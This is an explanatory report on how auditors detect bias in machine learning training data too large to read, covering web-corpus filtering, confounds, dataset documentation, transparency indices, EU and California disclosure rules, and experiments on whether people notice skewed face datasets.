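# Detecting bias in machine learning models whose training data is too large to inspect

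## What there is to detect, and why nobody can read the data

In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to fit examples instead of following rules written by hand. Engineers call the adjusted program a model and the examples its training data. A model that sorts job applications or answers questions reproduces patterns in its examples, including unwanted ones. For the purpose of detection, bias is a systematic tilt in data or in a model's outputs tied to some attribute, such as a person's sex, race, age or dialect. An audit is a planned search for such tilts, with a stated question and method.

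One person can check a dataset of a few thousand rows by hand, but current language models are trained on trillions of words of text that not even their developers have read. Auditors therefore look for bias indirectly, and how well they can do this depends on how the data was assembled and which parts of the system they are allowed to see.

### From web pages to a finished model

A language model learns by predicting text. The training program feeds it a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the token that came next more probable. Over trillions of repetitions, the model learns grammar and facts, along with the habits of the people who wrote the text, because the procedure does not distinguish between them.

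Most of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that has run since 2007. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest public accounts of what happens next. It describes a family of models built at the Allen Institute for AI, which published every stage of the work. The team began with 252.6 billion web documents. Rule-based filters removed spam, adult sites, repetitive pages and text in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion, less than 4% of the original documents. The team then sorted these into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, and trained many small models on different blends to find the proportions that gave the best test scores. The best blend gave heavy weight to science and software. Within a topic, the team could discard the lowest-rated pages and repeat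 the highest-rated ones up to seven times.

This first and largest stage is called pretraining. A shorter stage followed, on 100 billion tokens of selected material, more than half of it written by other models. The last stage was fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Here that dataset consisted of sample conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems with checkable solutions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused most of that recipe, gives the sizes of two of its steps as 2.1 million examples and then 150,000 pairs.

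### Tilt and unfairness

A tilt is the difference between how often an outcome *y* occurs with group *a* and how often it occurs with group *b*, written P(*y* | *a*) − P(*y* | *b*). When the concern is that a group is missing, the tilt is the difference between the group's share of the data and its share of a reference population. Judging whether a tilt is unfair requires a standard from outside the data. Few people would want to remove the association between women and pregnancy from a medical text, but an equally strong association between men and engineering may be an accurate labour statistic and still be objectionable in a tool that ranks job applicants.

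People can agree on how to describe a text but disagree on how to judge it. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, to rate texts from a web corpus. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, the raters' agreement was 0.62 on whether a native speaker had written a text, 0.19 on whether it was fit for a model to generate, and −0.02 on whether it was stereotyping. More careful measurement can better identify who wrote a text, but it is much less clear that it could ever settle whether the text demeans speakers of the language.

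### How a confound becomes a rule

Suppose a developer wants software that recognises emotion in faces and collects 1,000 correctly labelled photographs, 500 of happy people and 500 of sad people. Of the happy people, 450 are white, and of the sad people, 450 are Black. A rule based on skin colour alone would classify 900 of the photographs correctly, and the model may well learn this rule if skin colour is easier to compute than facial expression. On new photographs in which race and emotion are unrelated, the rule's accuracy would fall to 50%, because it labels happy Black people sad and sad white people happy.

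Race in this example is a confound, an attribute that is correlated with what the model is supposed to learn, so the model may learn the attribute instead. If all the happy faces were white and all the sad ones Black, a model could sort the training data correctly by either expression or race, and nothing in the data would show which was intended. Researchers at Penn State have shown ordinary viewers training sets roughly like this.

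Deleting the attribute is a weak remedy, because other features can act as proxies for it, as a name or a club membership can for ethnicity. *SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023) lists some proxies that auditors themselves use: pronouns and dialect in text, skin tone and apparent age in pictures. A program can count pronouns directly, but a second model usually has to estimate age, and that model may have biases of its own. Deas and colleagues had this problem when they used an automatic classifier to find African American Language and asked native speakers to check a sample. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the documents to which the classifier gave a probability between 50 and 60%, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms and artists' names, including Lil Wayne, which showed that the classifier had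 also learned a proxy.

### Where tilts get in

The most obvious distortion is that some kinds of language are almost missing from the data. Deas and colleagues found African American Language in between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents across twelve public corpora. The corpus with the highest share had gone through relatively little filtering. Even these shares may be too high, because the classifier produced many false positives.

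Data can also be biased in what appears alongside the groups it includes. Auditors measure this as co-occurrence, how often two things appear in the same document or image. In C4, an older web corpus that many models have used, Díaz and colleagues found dementia and degeneration among the words most strongly tied to terms for old age. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports that in FineWeb, a large public web collection from Hugging Face, religious words were associated with intimacy, as in "christian dating" and "jewish singles". In a subset selected for educational value, "man" was associated with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy".

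The making of that subset shows how labels can skew a dataset. Penedo and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3, score 460,000 pages for educational quality from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier to imitate the scores and ran it over the whole collection. The classifier reached 82% on a standard accuracy measure, but this was measured against Llama's own scores, so it shows how well the two models agree. The selected pages had more on education, history and politics than the full collection, and less on business, entertainment and travel. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that quality classifiers also respond to confounds such as the length of a text.

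Filters distort training data through what they remove. C4's makers dropped every document that contained any word from a blocklist. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list was originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. It included "sex", so sex education pages that used the word were dropped too. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters over web sentences that mention gender or region of origin. Among the sentences flagged by at least one filter, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary accounted for 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. A lexicon of slurs showed a small difference in the opposite direction, 3.5% against 5.7%, because it lacks the relevant vocabulary. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged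 sentences they judged, although this figure comes from a set of 500 that the researchers had weighted towards disputed cases. Filters also miss much of what people might expect them to remove. The quality filters tested in *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) left most of the toxic content in place.

Finally, some training data is synthetic, meaning that a model generated it. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the Trinity models, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text. A model trained on rephrased text can pick up the biases of the model that rephrased it. Sometimes this happens through data with no visible connection to the bias, an effect called subliminal learning.

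### Where the data now comes from

The broadest evidence on sourcing comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer collective of researchers. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) traced 3,916 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024 to their original sources, working by hand through repositories, websites and papers. The text portion covers only fine-tuning datasets, not the large pretraining collections.

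Speech datasets once came mainly from telephone calls, audiobooks and recruited speakers. Since 2018 internet video has displaced them. YouTube supplies nearly a million hours each of speech and video, about 70% of each total, and the next largest source supplies less than a tenth as much. The web and encyclopedias are still the main sources of text, but synthetic text is growing fastest. In 2020 there was less than 0.1% as much synthetic text as text from web encyclopedias, and by 2024 there was 10% as much. Dataset makers most often named ChatGPT as the generator, without specifying the version.

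The change matters for bias because collectors now know less about the people in their data. Someone who records 500 volunteers can write down their ages and accents, but nobody has that information for everyone in a million hours of YouTube. More information is lost when people copy datasets into larger ones. Longpre and colleagues found that they often leave out details about the sources.

The audit also measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every country contributes equally and approaches 1 when one country contributes everything. For the organisations that make the datasets, the coefficient was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video. The number of countries and languages has risen year by year, but geographical concentration has not changed significantly since 2013. North American and European organisations account for 93% of the text tokens, and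 African and South American organisations account for less than 0.2%. These figures describe who assembled the data, which is only a rough guide to who is represented in it.

### The reading time

FineWeb, described by Penedo and colleagues, held 15 trillion tokens at its release, and Hugging Face's *FineWeb* page lists its size on disk as 44 terabytes. Hugging Face (2024) has since added newer crawls. The release version comes to about 11.25 trillion words, using the common rule of thumb that a token of English is about 0.75 words. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take about 86,000 years without a break, or more than 250,000 years at eight hours a day.

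FineWeb is no longer especially large. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens. The fine-tuning data is far smaller, 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3 according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), and still beyond any one person. The same arithmetic gives these times, which are rougher for code and for languages other than English:

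| Training text | Tokens | Years of unbroken reading |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4, pretraining | 32 trillion | 183,000 |
| FineWeb at release | 15 trillion | 86,000 |
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 5.93 trillion | 34,000 |
| Olmo 3, fine-tuning | 45 billion | 257 |

In theory, 86,000 people could read FineWeb in a year. They would probably still miss most of what matters, because skew lies in the proportions of the whole collection and doesn't show in any single item. Each photograph in the face example is an ordinary picture with a correct label, and each sentence about a nurse who finished her shift is unobjectionable. To find the skew, the readers would have to decide beforehand which attributes to record, record them consistently, and add up the results. They would learn nothing about dialect from a tally of occupation by sex.

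Missing text is even harder to detect, because a deleted document leaves no visible gap. In the corpus where African American Language made up 0.007% of documents, a random sample of 10,000 would contain fewer than one example on average, and a person reading it would have no particular reason to notice what was missing.

### What an auditor may see

Developers give different auditors different kinds of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the options, and three of them matter most for detecting bias.

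An auditor with access to the training data can count how often attributes occur together. In the face example, a tally of race against emotion reveals the 90-to-10 split and which photographs produce it. The tally cannot show whether the model adopted the skin-colour rule or learned to read expressions despite the split.

White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. The auditor can then look for an internal signal that tracks race. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had professed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than any number of answers that showed none. They add that methods for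 reading activations remain imperfect. White-box access typically doesn't include the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. That is enough to test the face classifier on smiling Black faces and count the errors, provided the auditor thinks to vary race. A finite set of queries can prove that a fault exists but not that the model has none, and the auditor's assumptions influence the result through the choice of queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* still treats this access as the minimum for any audit, because it yields evidence about the system that people will use. That seems right, as does the argument by Casper and colleagues that black-box access is useful but falls well short of a rigorous audit.

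Developers can release a model's weights without releasing its training data. Penedo and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 and Mixtral, two widely used model families, made the weights public but did not release the pretraining data and barely documented it. At the start of 2024, outside auditors could in most cases only query the leading commercial systems. Olmo 3 is one of the few models whose data, weights and outputs are all available to outsiders, but its pretraining text would still take 34,000 years to read.

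## Reading the documentation

An audit usually begins with whatever the developer has published about the training data. Reading it takes a few hours and requires no permission, and for most commercial models it is the only direct evidence outsiders have about the data. An auditor can learn from good documentation where the text came from, which languages it is in and what the developer removed. These facts suggest which biases to look for. Occasionally the developer has already measured a bias and reported it.

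### What the forms cover

For a long time dataset makers had no standard way to describe their work. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) cites two surveys of conference papers in language technology, in which 33% to 81% of the papers did not name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English. Between 2018 and 2022 researchers proposed four standard forms for describing datasets.

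The best-known documentation format is the datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed it for data, modelled on the sheet that comes with every electronic component and describes its operating characteristics. The creators of a dataset answer a list of questions in prose, from why they made it to who will maintain it. A few of the answers could expose a bias. Creators state whether the data is a sample of something larger, whether the sample is representative, and how they checked. If the dataset identifies subpopulations, such as age groups or genders, they describe how each is distributed. They also describe anything about the dataset's composition or collection that could lead to unfair treatment of a group.

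The question about subpopulations asks for a description only if the dataset identifies them. Nobody has labelled the people whose writing is in a web corpus by age or gender, so its creators can truthfully answer no and skip the description. Gebru and colleagues accept that even creators may be unable to answer every question, and recommend answering as many as possible. They don't want software to fill in the answers, because they hope the work will make creators reflect on their choices.

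Data statements, which Bender and Friedman designed for language data, cover demographics in more detail. Dataset makers report the age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of the people who produced the text, and nearly the same details for its annotators. They also explain why they chose these texts, which Bender and Friedman consider especially important when a dataset is too large to inspect by hand. An auditor of bias would most like to have this form, but it is also the hardest to complete for a modern corpus. Bender and Friedman concede that precise demographic information may be unavailable for web text, and they advise makers to say so, since readers learn something from an explicit gap.

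Model cards describe the trained model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- or two-page document centered on test results broken down by group and by combinations of groups. They explain the need for combinations with a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges concluded that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work, but the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. A model card with such breakdowns directly shows differences in the model's performance between groups. It may contain little about the training data, a section that Mitchell, Wu and colleagues warn "May not be possible to provide in practice".

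The most elaborate form is the data card. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), in *Data Cards*, worked with 12 teams at a large technology company to produce 22 cards, and identified 31 themes. One theme is "known patterns (correlations, biases, skews)" in the data, and others cover the representation of people and any evaluations of fairness. Each theme has questions at three depths. For sensitive attributes, the makers first tick which ones the data contains, such as race or religion. Next they state whether each one was collected on purpose or could be inferred from the data. Last, they explain why the attributes are there and how they might affect the dataset's use. Makers found these last questions the hardest because they had to put unwritten knowledge into words, but these were the questions that helped people assess risks.

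One of these cards described 30,000 images in which annotators had marked people's apparent age and gender. Nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown". The company's reviewers could not tell whether this was acceptable, and their questions led to a discussion of when annotators should use that label. The overall percentage can't show whether the labels are biased, so an auditor would want to know whether annotators chose "unknown" more often for some groups than for others.

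Counts of single attributes can also make a biased dataset look balanced. In the earlier example of happy and sad faces, a datasheet would list equal numbers of white and Black people and equal numbers of each emotion. A table of race against emotion would show the imbalance, but the makers would have to suspect a connection before they drew one up.

### Whether a datasheet helps people notice

Even a candid document helps only if readers take in what it contains. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested this with 23 people who work with or study machine learning. (The experiment also appeared as a journal article in 2021.) Each participant received 171 training photographs and a request from a fictional chain of jewellery shops for software that would detect faces, recognise repeat offenders and eventually predict suspicious behaviour. Boyd had deliberately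 chosen an unbalanced set of photographs, of which about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people.

Eleven randomly chosen participants also got a datasheet. Everyone had about 25 minutes to plan an approach while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plan and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal problems.

Ten of the eleven people who had the datasheet read at least part of it. Seven of the eleven raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the twelve who had no datasheet. The difference is encouraging, but the groups are very small. If datasheets had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in five (p ≈ 0.22, Fisher's exact test).

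The groups hardly differed on biased data. Five of the eleven people with a datasheet mentioned the unrepresentative photographs unprompted, as did four of the twelve without one. This result is more important for an auditor, because the datasheet stated that the photographs came from a website whose users were heavily male and white, yet about half of those who read it did not bring this up while they worked. Boyd points out that some may have noticed and thought it irrelevant to the task. One participant reached the questions about identifiable people and said, "Do I care? No, no, really don't care", but became uncomfortable a little later, after reading that nobody had analysed the effects on the people photographed.

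Another participant, who had no datasheet, mentioned a well-known project on bias in facial recognition before opening the photographs. After looking at them, the participant thought the data was "almost uniformly distributed". A table of counts would have corrected that impression.

Asking people directly worked better than either the datasheet or the data. By the end of the interviews, all but one of the 23 participants had named at least one ethical problem, and the exception was the person who had not opened the datasheet. Boyd suggests that companies could similarly ask their engineers about ethical problems from time to time. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were thinking about race and policing, so both groups may have been unusually alert to such problems.

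### How much makers write down

Most datasets do not come with anything like Boyd's datasheet. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the documentation of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four public repositories, against a list drawn mostly from the datasheet questions. The study dates from 2023 despite its later posting, and 70 of the datasets had had no update since the start of 2021. The pattern is still worth knowing:

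| Type of information | Share of datasets that provide it |
|---|---|
| Tasks people have used the data for | 95% |
| Description of the items | 92% |
| Number of items | 90% |
| Licence and terms of use | 79% |
| How the makers collected the data | 53% |
| Sampling, cleaning and labelling | 39% |
| When the makers collected the data | 19% |
| Offensive content or biases | 3% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
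| Likely effects on the people in the data | 0% |

Dataset makers write documentation for people who want to use the data, who mainly need to know what it contains and what they may do with it. Only three of the 100 pages had any information on offensive content or biases, and all three were on Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models and also makes its own. None of the 100 gave correlations with "ground truth", meaning trusted outside data such as a census. An auditor needs such a comparison to show that a group is under-represented.

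Rondina and colleagues read only each dataset's download page, so some of the missing information may appear in academic papers. They recorded whether information was present but did not check whether it was correct. The table is therefore a guide to what a typical user will see.

The layout of a repository strongly affects what its documentation includes. Hugging Face and the UC Irvine repository have a place for links to work that uses a dataset, and at least 92% of their datasets had such links. None of the datasets on the other two repositories did. A repository could probably get more dataset makers to write about bias by adding a field for it.

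Some of the answers would also be worthless. Pushkarna and colleagues found that teams often copied a finished card for a similar dataset, including its errors, instead of starting from the template. Teams that were unsure of an answer wrote "N/A", so readers couldn't tell whether the question didn't apply or the team didn't know. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* similarly concludes, from interviews with 14 practitioners at one large technology company, that documentation was "largely ad hoc and myopic in nature".

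Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, read 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, test metrics and computing requirements. About 60% mentioned bias and fairness, but rarely in depth. The cards used 947 different section titles, including 97 for usage information alone, so an auditor who searches for a standard heading will miss much of what is there.

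A smaller study, *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025), had similar results. It compared ten model cards with 26 AI ethics guidelines and found that developers wrote mainly about capability and reliability and neglected fairness. The sample is small, but five of the cards came from a list that earlier studies had singled out as good, which makes the neglect harder to attribute to an unlucky selection.

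### What the largest companies disclose

The longest-running measure of openness among big developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities started in 2023. They score companies on 100 indicators, each a fact that a company could disclose about how it built a model or how people use it. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 40.69 across 13 companies. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while the image company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI scored 14 each.

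The average score fell from 58 to about 41 only partly because companies disclosed less. The researchers also rewrote the indicators in 2025, making several harder to satisfy, and added companies that turned out to be secretive. According to the project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports on themselves, but only 30% did in 2025. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies. Some companies stopped publishing facts they had published before. Meta's score fell by 29 points and that of the French company Mistral by 37.

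Training data was among the most opaque subjects in all three editions. Twenty of the 2025 indicators concern it, and five of those cover its properties: its size, its mix of languages and of subject areas, whether outsiders can access it, and whether they could reproduce it. The mix of languages comes closest to describing the people who wrote the data, but a company could satisfy all five indicators without revealing whose writing the model was trained on.

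Scores like these depend heavily on what the scorers count. Mamirov and colleagues used their own scheme to score public documents for 50 models, with three language models grading by majority vote. xAI was among the best, at about 80%. The scheme gives 45% of the points to safety tests and severe risks, 15% to data, and 3% to evaluations of fairness and bias. A company with thorough safety reports can score well while publishing almost nothing about its data, so an auditor should check the scores on the data items, not just the total.

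### What the law requires

Two laws now require developers to describe their training data publicly. Under the European Union's AI Act, anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, following an official template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline".

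The template has three parts. In the first, the provider identifies itself and the model, gives the size of the training data in broad ranges, and describes the types of content and the languages. The second lists the data sources: public datasets, licensed and other private data, scraped websites, data from users, and synthetic data. For scraped material, large providers must name the top 10% of internet domains by volume. The third describes how the provider respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

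The template does not require a count of people by sex, age or ethnic group, or any measure of skew, though a provider may describe the demographic character of the data in free text. The list of domains is probably the most useful element for detecting bias, because an auditor can work out which countries and kinds of site dominate it. This evidence is still indirect, because a domain name shows who published a page but often reveals little about who wrote it.

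California's AB 2013 has applied since January 1, 2026. Developers of generative AI must post a high-level summary of their datasets that covers twelve items. Four are about origin and rights:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they contain material under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Three are about scale and time:

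- the number of data points, for which a range is enough
- the period of collection
- the date when the developer first used the data

Two are about people, though only as a matter of privacy:

- whether the data includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information

The remaining three call for short descriptions:

- how the datasets serve the purpose of the system
- what types of data points they contain
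- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why

None of the twelve items covers demographic composition or skew. A developer could mention either when describing the types of data points, but is not required to. The item on cleaning may be the most useful to an auditor, who can ask whether a disclosed filter removed more text about some groups than about others. But a "high-level summary" need not include the filter's word list, and the filter's effect is hard to predict without it.

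### How the European summaries score

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, has collected and graded the European summaries. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 that the group had found, of which it had graded 64, each for transparency and for usefulness. The grades run from A+ down to F. Three small open projects, the French company Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France, did much better than the largest developers:

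| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | B+ to A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |

Of the 64 graded summaries, 27 got a D+ or worse for usefulness. The lab complains that summaries are hard to find, vague and incomplete.

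The three projects with the highest grades had deliberately been open about their data from the start, and for them writing a good summary mostly meant writing down what they had already made public. Being small or releasing model weights does not guarantee a good grade. Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek both release weights, and their summaries got C and D+ respectively on both scales. Commercial companies can still do well, as Bria AI, which sells image generation, got B+ and A+.

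AIAL also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it could find none. Fourteen are Google's, six are Anthropic's, and OpenAI and IBM have four each. IBM's inclusion is surprising because it scored 95 on the Transparency Index. The lab calls the list preliminary. Some of the missing summaries may exist, because providers have no standard place to put them and the lab says that finding them was its largest difficulty. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The EU's AI Office has been investigating compliance, and fines are possible.

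The grades rate the documents, so a provider could earn an A+ for an exact and readable account of a badly skewed corpus, and that would be a good outcome for an auditor.

### The developers' case

Developers have several reasons for writing so little, and the one they press hardest is that training data is a trade secret. In late December 2025, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop AB 2013 (*xAI v. Bonta*). The company argued that the law would destroy the value of its trade secrets, which the US Constitution protects as property, and would compel it to speak. In March 2026 a federal district judge declined to block the law while the case went on. He accepted that details of datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its datasets too generally to show that it had any trade secrets in them.

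The argument has some merit. A competitor who could read a developer's mix of topics in a public document would save the expense of experiments like those behind Olmo 3. The people who designed the forms accept some limits on disclosure. Mitchell and colleagues write that their section on model details should not oblige anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques, and Pushkarna and colleagues warn that too much transparency can help attackers.

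But competitors may not want the information that would help most with bias. A rival would learn very little of commercial use from the share of documents in African American Language, or from a table of how often a corpus links women and men to various occupations. Competition is a good reason to withhold the details of how a model was built, but a weaker reason to withhold statistics like these.

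The better objection is cost. Someone has to produce the statistics, and the tools for doing so are unreliable, as with the dialect classifier whose most confident choices were mostly wrong. Mamirov and colleagues write that thorough documentation takes dedicated staff, and that the facts are scattered among engineers, safety teams and communications departments that seldom work together. Developers also face several competing templates, and no authority chooses between them. The rewards may be modest. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that the cards had a moderate effect on how often people download a model, but downloads matter little to a company that sells access to its models instead of offering them for download.

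A developer could also fairly reply that the European summaries were meant for readers other than bias auditors. The AI Act gives copyright holders as an example, and the template's focus on sources, licences and opt-outs reflects that. It would be unfair to fault a company for omitting demographic figures that nobody required. The lab's criticism is that many summaries are too vague even for copyright holders to use. It argues that some providers obscure or omit information the template calls for, and that publishing a document should not by itself count as compliance.

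The critics have the stronger case on the existing duties, since organisations with far fewer staff have met them well. Whether developers should also have to report demographic skew is a harder question, because there is no reliable way yet to produce most of the numbers for web text.

### What the author did not look for

Even if a developer is willing to disclose everything and has the resources to do so, the document will contain only what its writers knew. The theme in the data card template is "known patterns", so a maker who has never compared two attributes has no pattern to report. Later audits of several well-documented datasets found content that the makers had not mentioned, and there is no reason to think that all of those makers were hiding it.

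Even an honest author can miss a filter's effects. A datasheet could have described the C4 blocklist accurately and completely without mentioning that it removed sex education pages, because people discovered this only by examining what the filter had removed.

An auditor can still learn a lot from a description of how the training data was collected and filtered. An auditor who reads that pages were selected using a word list can ask who else uses those words. Web addresses, collection dates and details of the model that scored pages for quality can prompt similar questions. Plain descriptions of procedure are preferable to general assurances about fairness partly because they let readers suspect problems that the author never considered.

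Gaps in the documentation are also useful if the author marks them honestly. Participants in Pushkarna and colleagues' studies reported that "known unknowns" mattered as much to their decisions as known facts. They wanted to know whether a figure was missing because it was secret, because it was irrelevant or because nobody had worked it out, and readers can't tell which from a blank or an "N/A". If nobody thought to measure a skew, readers won't see even a blank. For example, if the makers of a corpus counted its authors only by country and sex, readers will find those two tables and nothing to suggest that dialect was worth counting too.

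## Looking at examples by eye

An auditor with access to the data can look at examples directly. This takes little effort, and a person might notice something that the dataset's makers never thought to count. But when researchers showed ordinary people a heavily skewed set of faces, most saw nothing wrong with it. People are much better at spotting wrong labels, and they begin to suspect bias when they see a system make biased mistakes.

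### Happy white faces and sad Black faces

The most direct evidence comes from *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), in which Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar report three online experiments with 769 people. The researchers built 12 versions of a prototype that supposedly recognised emotions in faces. Participants saw a sample of its training photographs, and some also saw how it classified faces.

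Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes the samples. In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. The second dealt with missing groups, for example by showing only white people in both categories. The third compared five samples, and each participant saw one of them:

- happy white people and sad Black people
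- happy Black people and sad white people
- only white people
- only Black people
- both races, with no link between race and emotion

Most participants in the first two experiments were white. For the third, the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white people.

The researchers asked people whether the system treated every racial group equally. In all three experiments, most indicated that they had noticed no bias, though Penn State's account gives no percentages. According to Elon University's *Chris Chen advances AI communication research with new publications* (2024), Chen said after presenting the research at a conference that people rated the sample of happy white and sad Black faces as just as biased as a balanced one. This comparison is more informative because someone who never suspects bias will still be right about the balanced sample.

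Black participants in the third experiment were more likely than white participants to report bias, though often only when the unhappy faces were Black. The paper's abstract calls the overall result "a significant human cognitive limitation", which seems slightly too strong. Both groups looked at the same pictures, so the pattern was visible to both, and the difference in their reports probably comes from what they paid attention to.

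### Why mistakes persuade people

Participants reported bias when they saw the system misread Black faces but classify white faces correctly. Chen says that people then ignore the training data and judge the system by its results.

In *PSU study*, a local newspaper article, Rogers reports Sundar's two explanations for why people missed the bias. One is that participants focused on the system's task, checking whether a face was happy or sad, and didn't think about race. The other is a "machine heuristic", the belief that machines are objective and neutral. The first explanation fits the results better, since people were willing to call the machine biased once it made racially lopsided errors. Even then, Sundar adds, many dismissed the errors as a one-time failure.

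An earlier experiment supports the first explanation. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people a similar sample of happy and sad faces. About half the participants saw only correct labels, while the others saw a sample in which half the labels were wrong. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the labelling was accurate and free of error. The average was 6.10 for the correct labels and 1.77 for the faulty ones, a gap of 3.64 standard deviations, so almost everyone must have noticed the errors.

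A viewer can spot a wrong label in a single photograph, such as a smiling face captioned "sad". But the viewer has to compare many photographs, and sort them by race, to see that race and emotion are correlated, even though race isn't part of the task.

Chen and Sundar next showed some participants how the system had supposedly classified four new faces, two Black and two white. In the biased version, it got both white faces right and both Black faces wrong. Participants rated the system's racial bias at 4.07 on average, against 1.70 when it got all four right. The difference is large, at 1.75 standard deviations, but 4 is the midpoint of the scale, so the average participant was roughly undecided. This was reasonable, because a system that makes two mistakes at random on these four faces will get both Black faces wrong one time in six.

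The same experiment gives a reason to worry about showing people samples at all. Correct labels made the training data seem more credible, which increased people's trust. Seeing biased results cancelled the effect on how competent people thought the system was, but not the effect on their willingness to follow its advice. Chen and Sundar estimate that the added credibility raised that willingness by 1.4 to 1.8 points even among people who had just seen the system misread both Black faces. A related experiment with 597 people, *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), found that signs of racial diversity in training data made people expect fairer results. A sample of happy white and sad Black faces is both racially diverse and correctly labelled, so it could reassure people in both ways.

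### What the face experiments leave open

The headline of Penn State's account, that most users "cannot identify" the bias, overstates what the participants' answers show. Participants were asked whether the system treated groups equally, which is a different question from whether its training sample was skewed. A participant could see that all the sad faces were Black and still answer that the system was fair, perhaps because she assumed that a program for reading expressions would ignore skin colour. The researchers wanted to know whether people make the whole inference from data to behaviour, so their question cannot show whether participants missed the skew or noticed it but didn't expect it to affect the system.

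Although the samples were small, a dozen pictures are enough to reveal a perfect confound to anyone who thinks to look for it. By Sundar's description, the happy faces were all white and the sad faces all Black. If someone assigned six white and six Black faces at random to six happy and six sad places, the chance that all the happy faces would be white is 1 in 924. A real dataset is likely to have a weaker skew, in an attribute less conspicuous than race, and even an attentive viewer would learn very little about it from a dozen pictures.

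It matters more that the participants were laypeople. There is little evidence on specialists. In Boyd's datasheet experiment, only nine of the 23 machine learning workers and students mentioned the unbalanced photographs unprompted, but nobody had told them to audit the data. *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias* (2020) tested people with one to seven years of experience in the field, but gave them reports in which software had already calculated the differences between groups. Even so, some people in the pilot took more than two hours to audit one model, until the researchers limited which groups they had to check.

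A better experiment would ask a question with a right answer. *Two4Two* (2021) describes a set of computer-drawn animals in which researchers can plant biases, including ones intended to be hard to notice in the training data. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) uses these animals to test people. Participants look at 50 of a model's predictions and mark features such as colour, body shape and legs as relevant or irrelevant to its decisions. Their views about fairness and race don't affect their answers, so a wrong answer shows that they failed to find the pattern.

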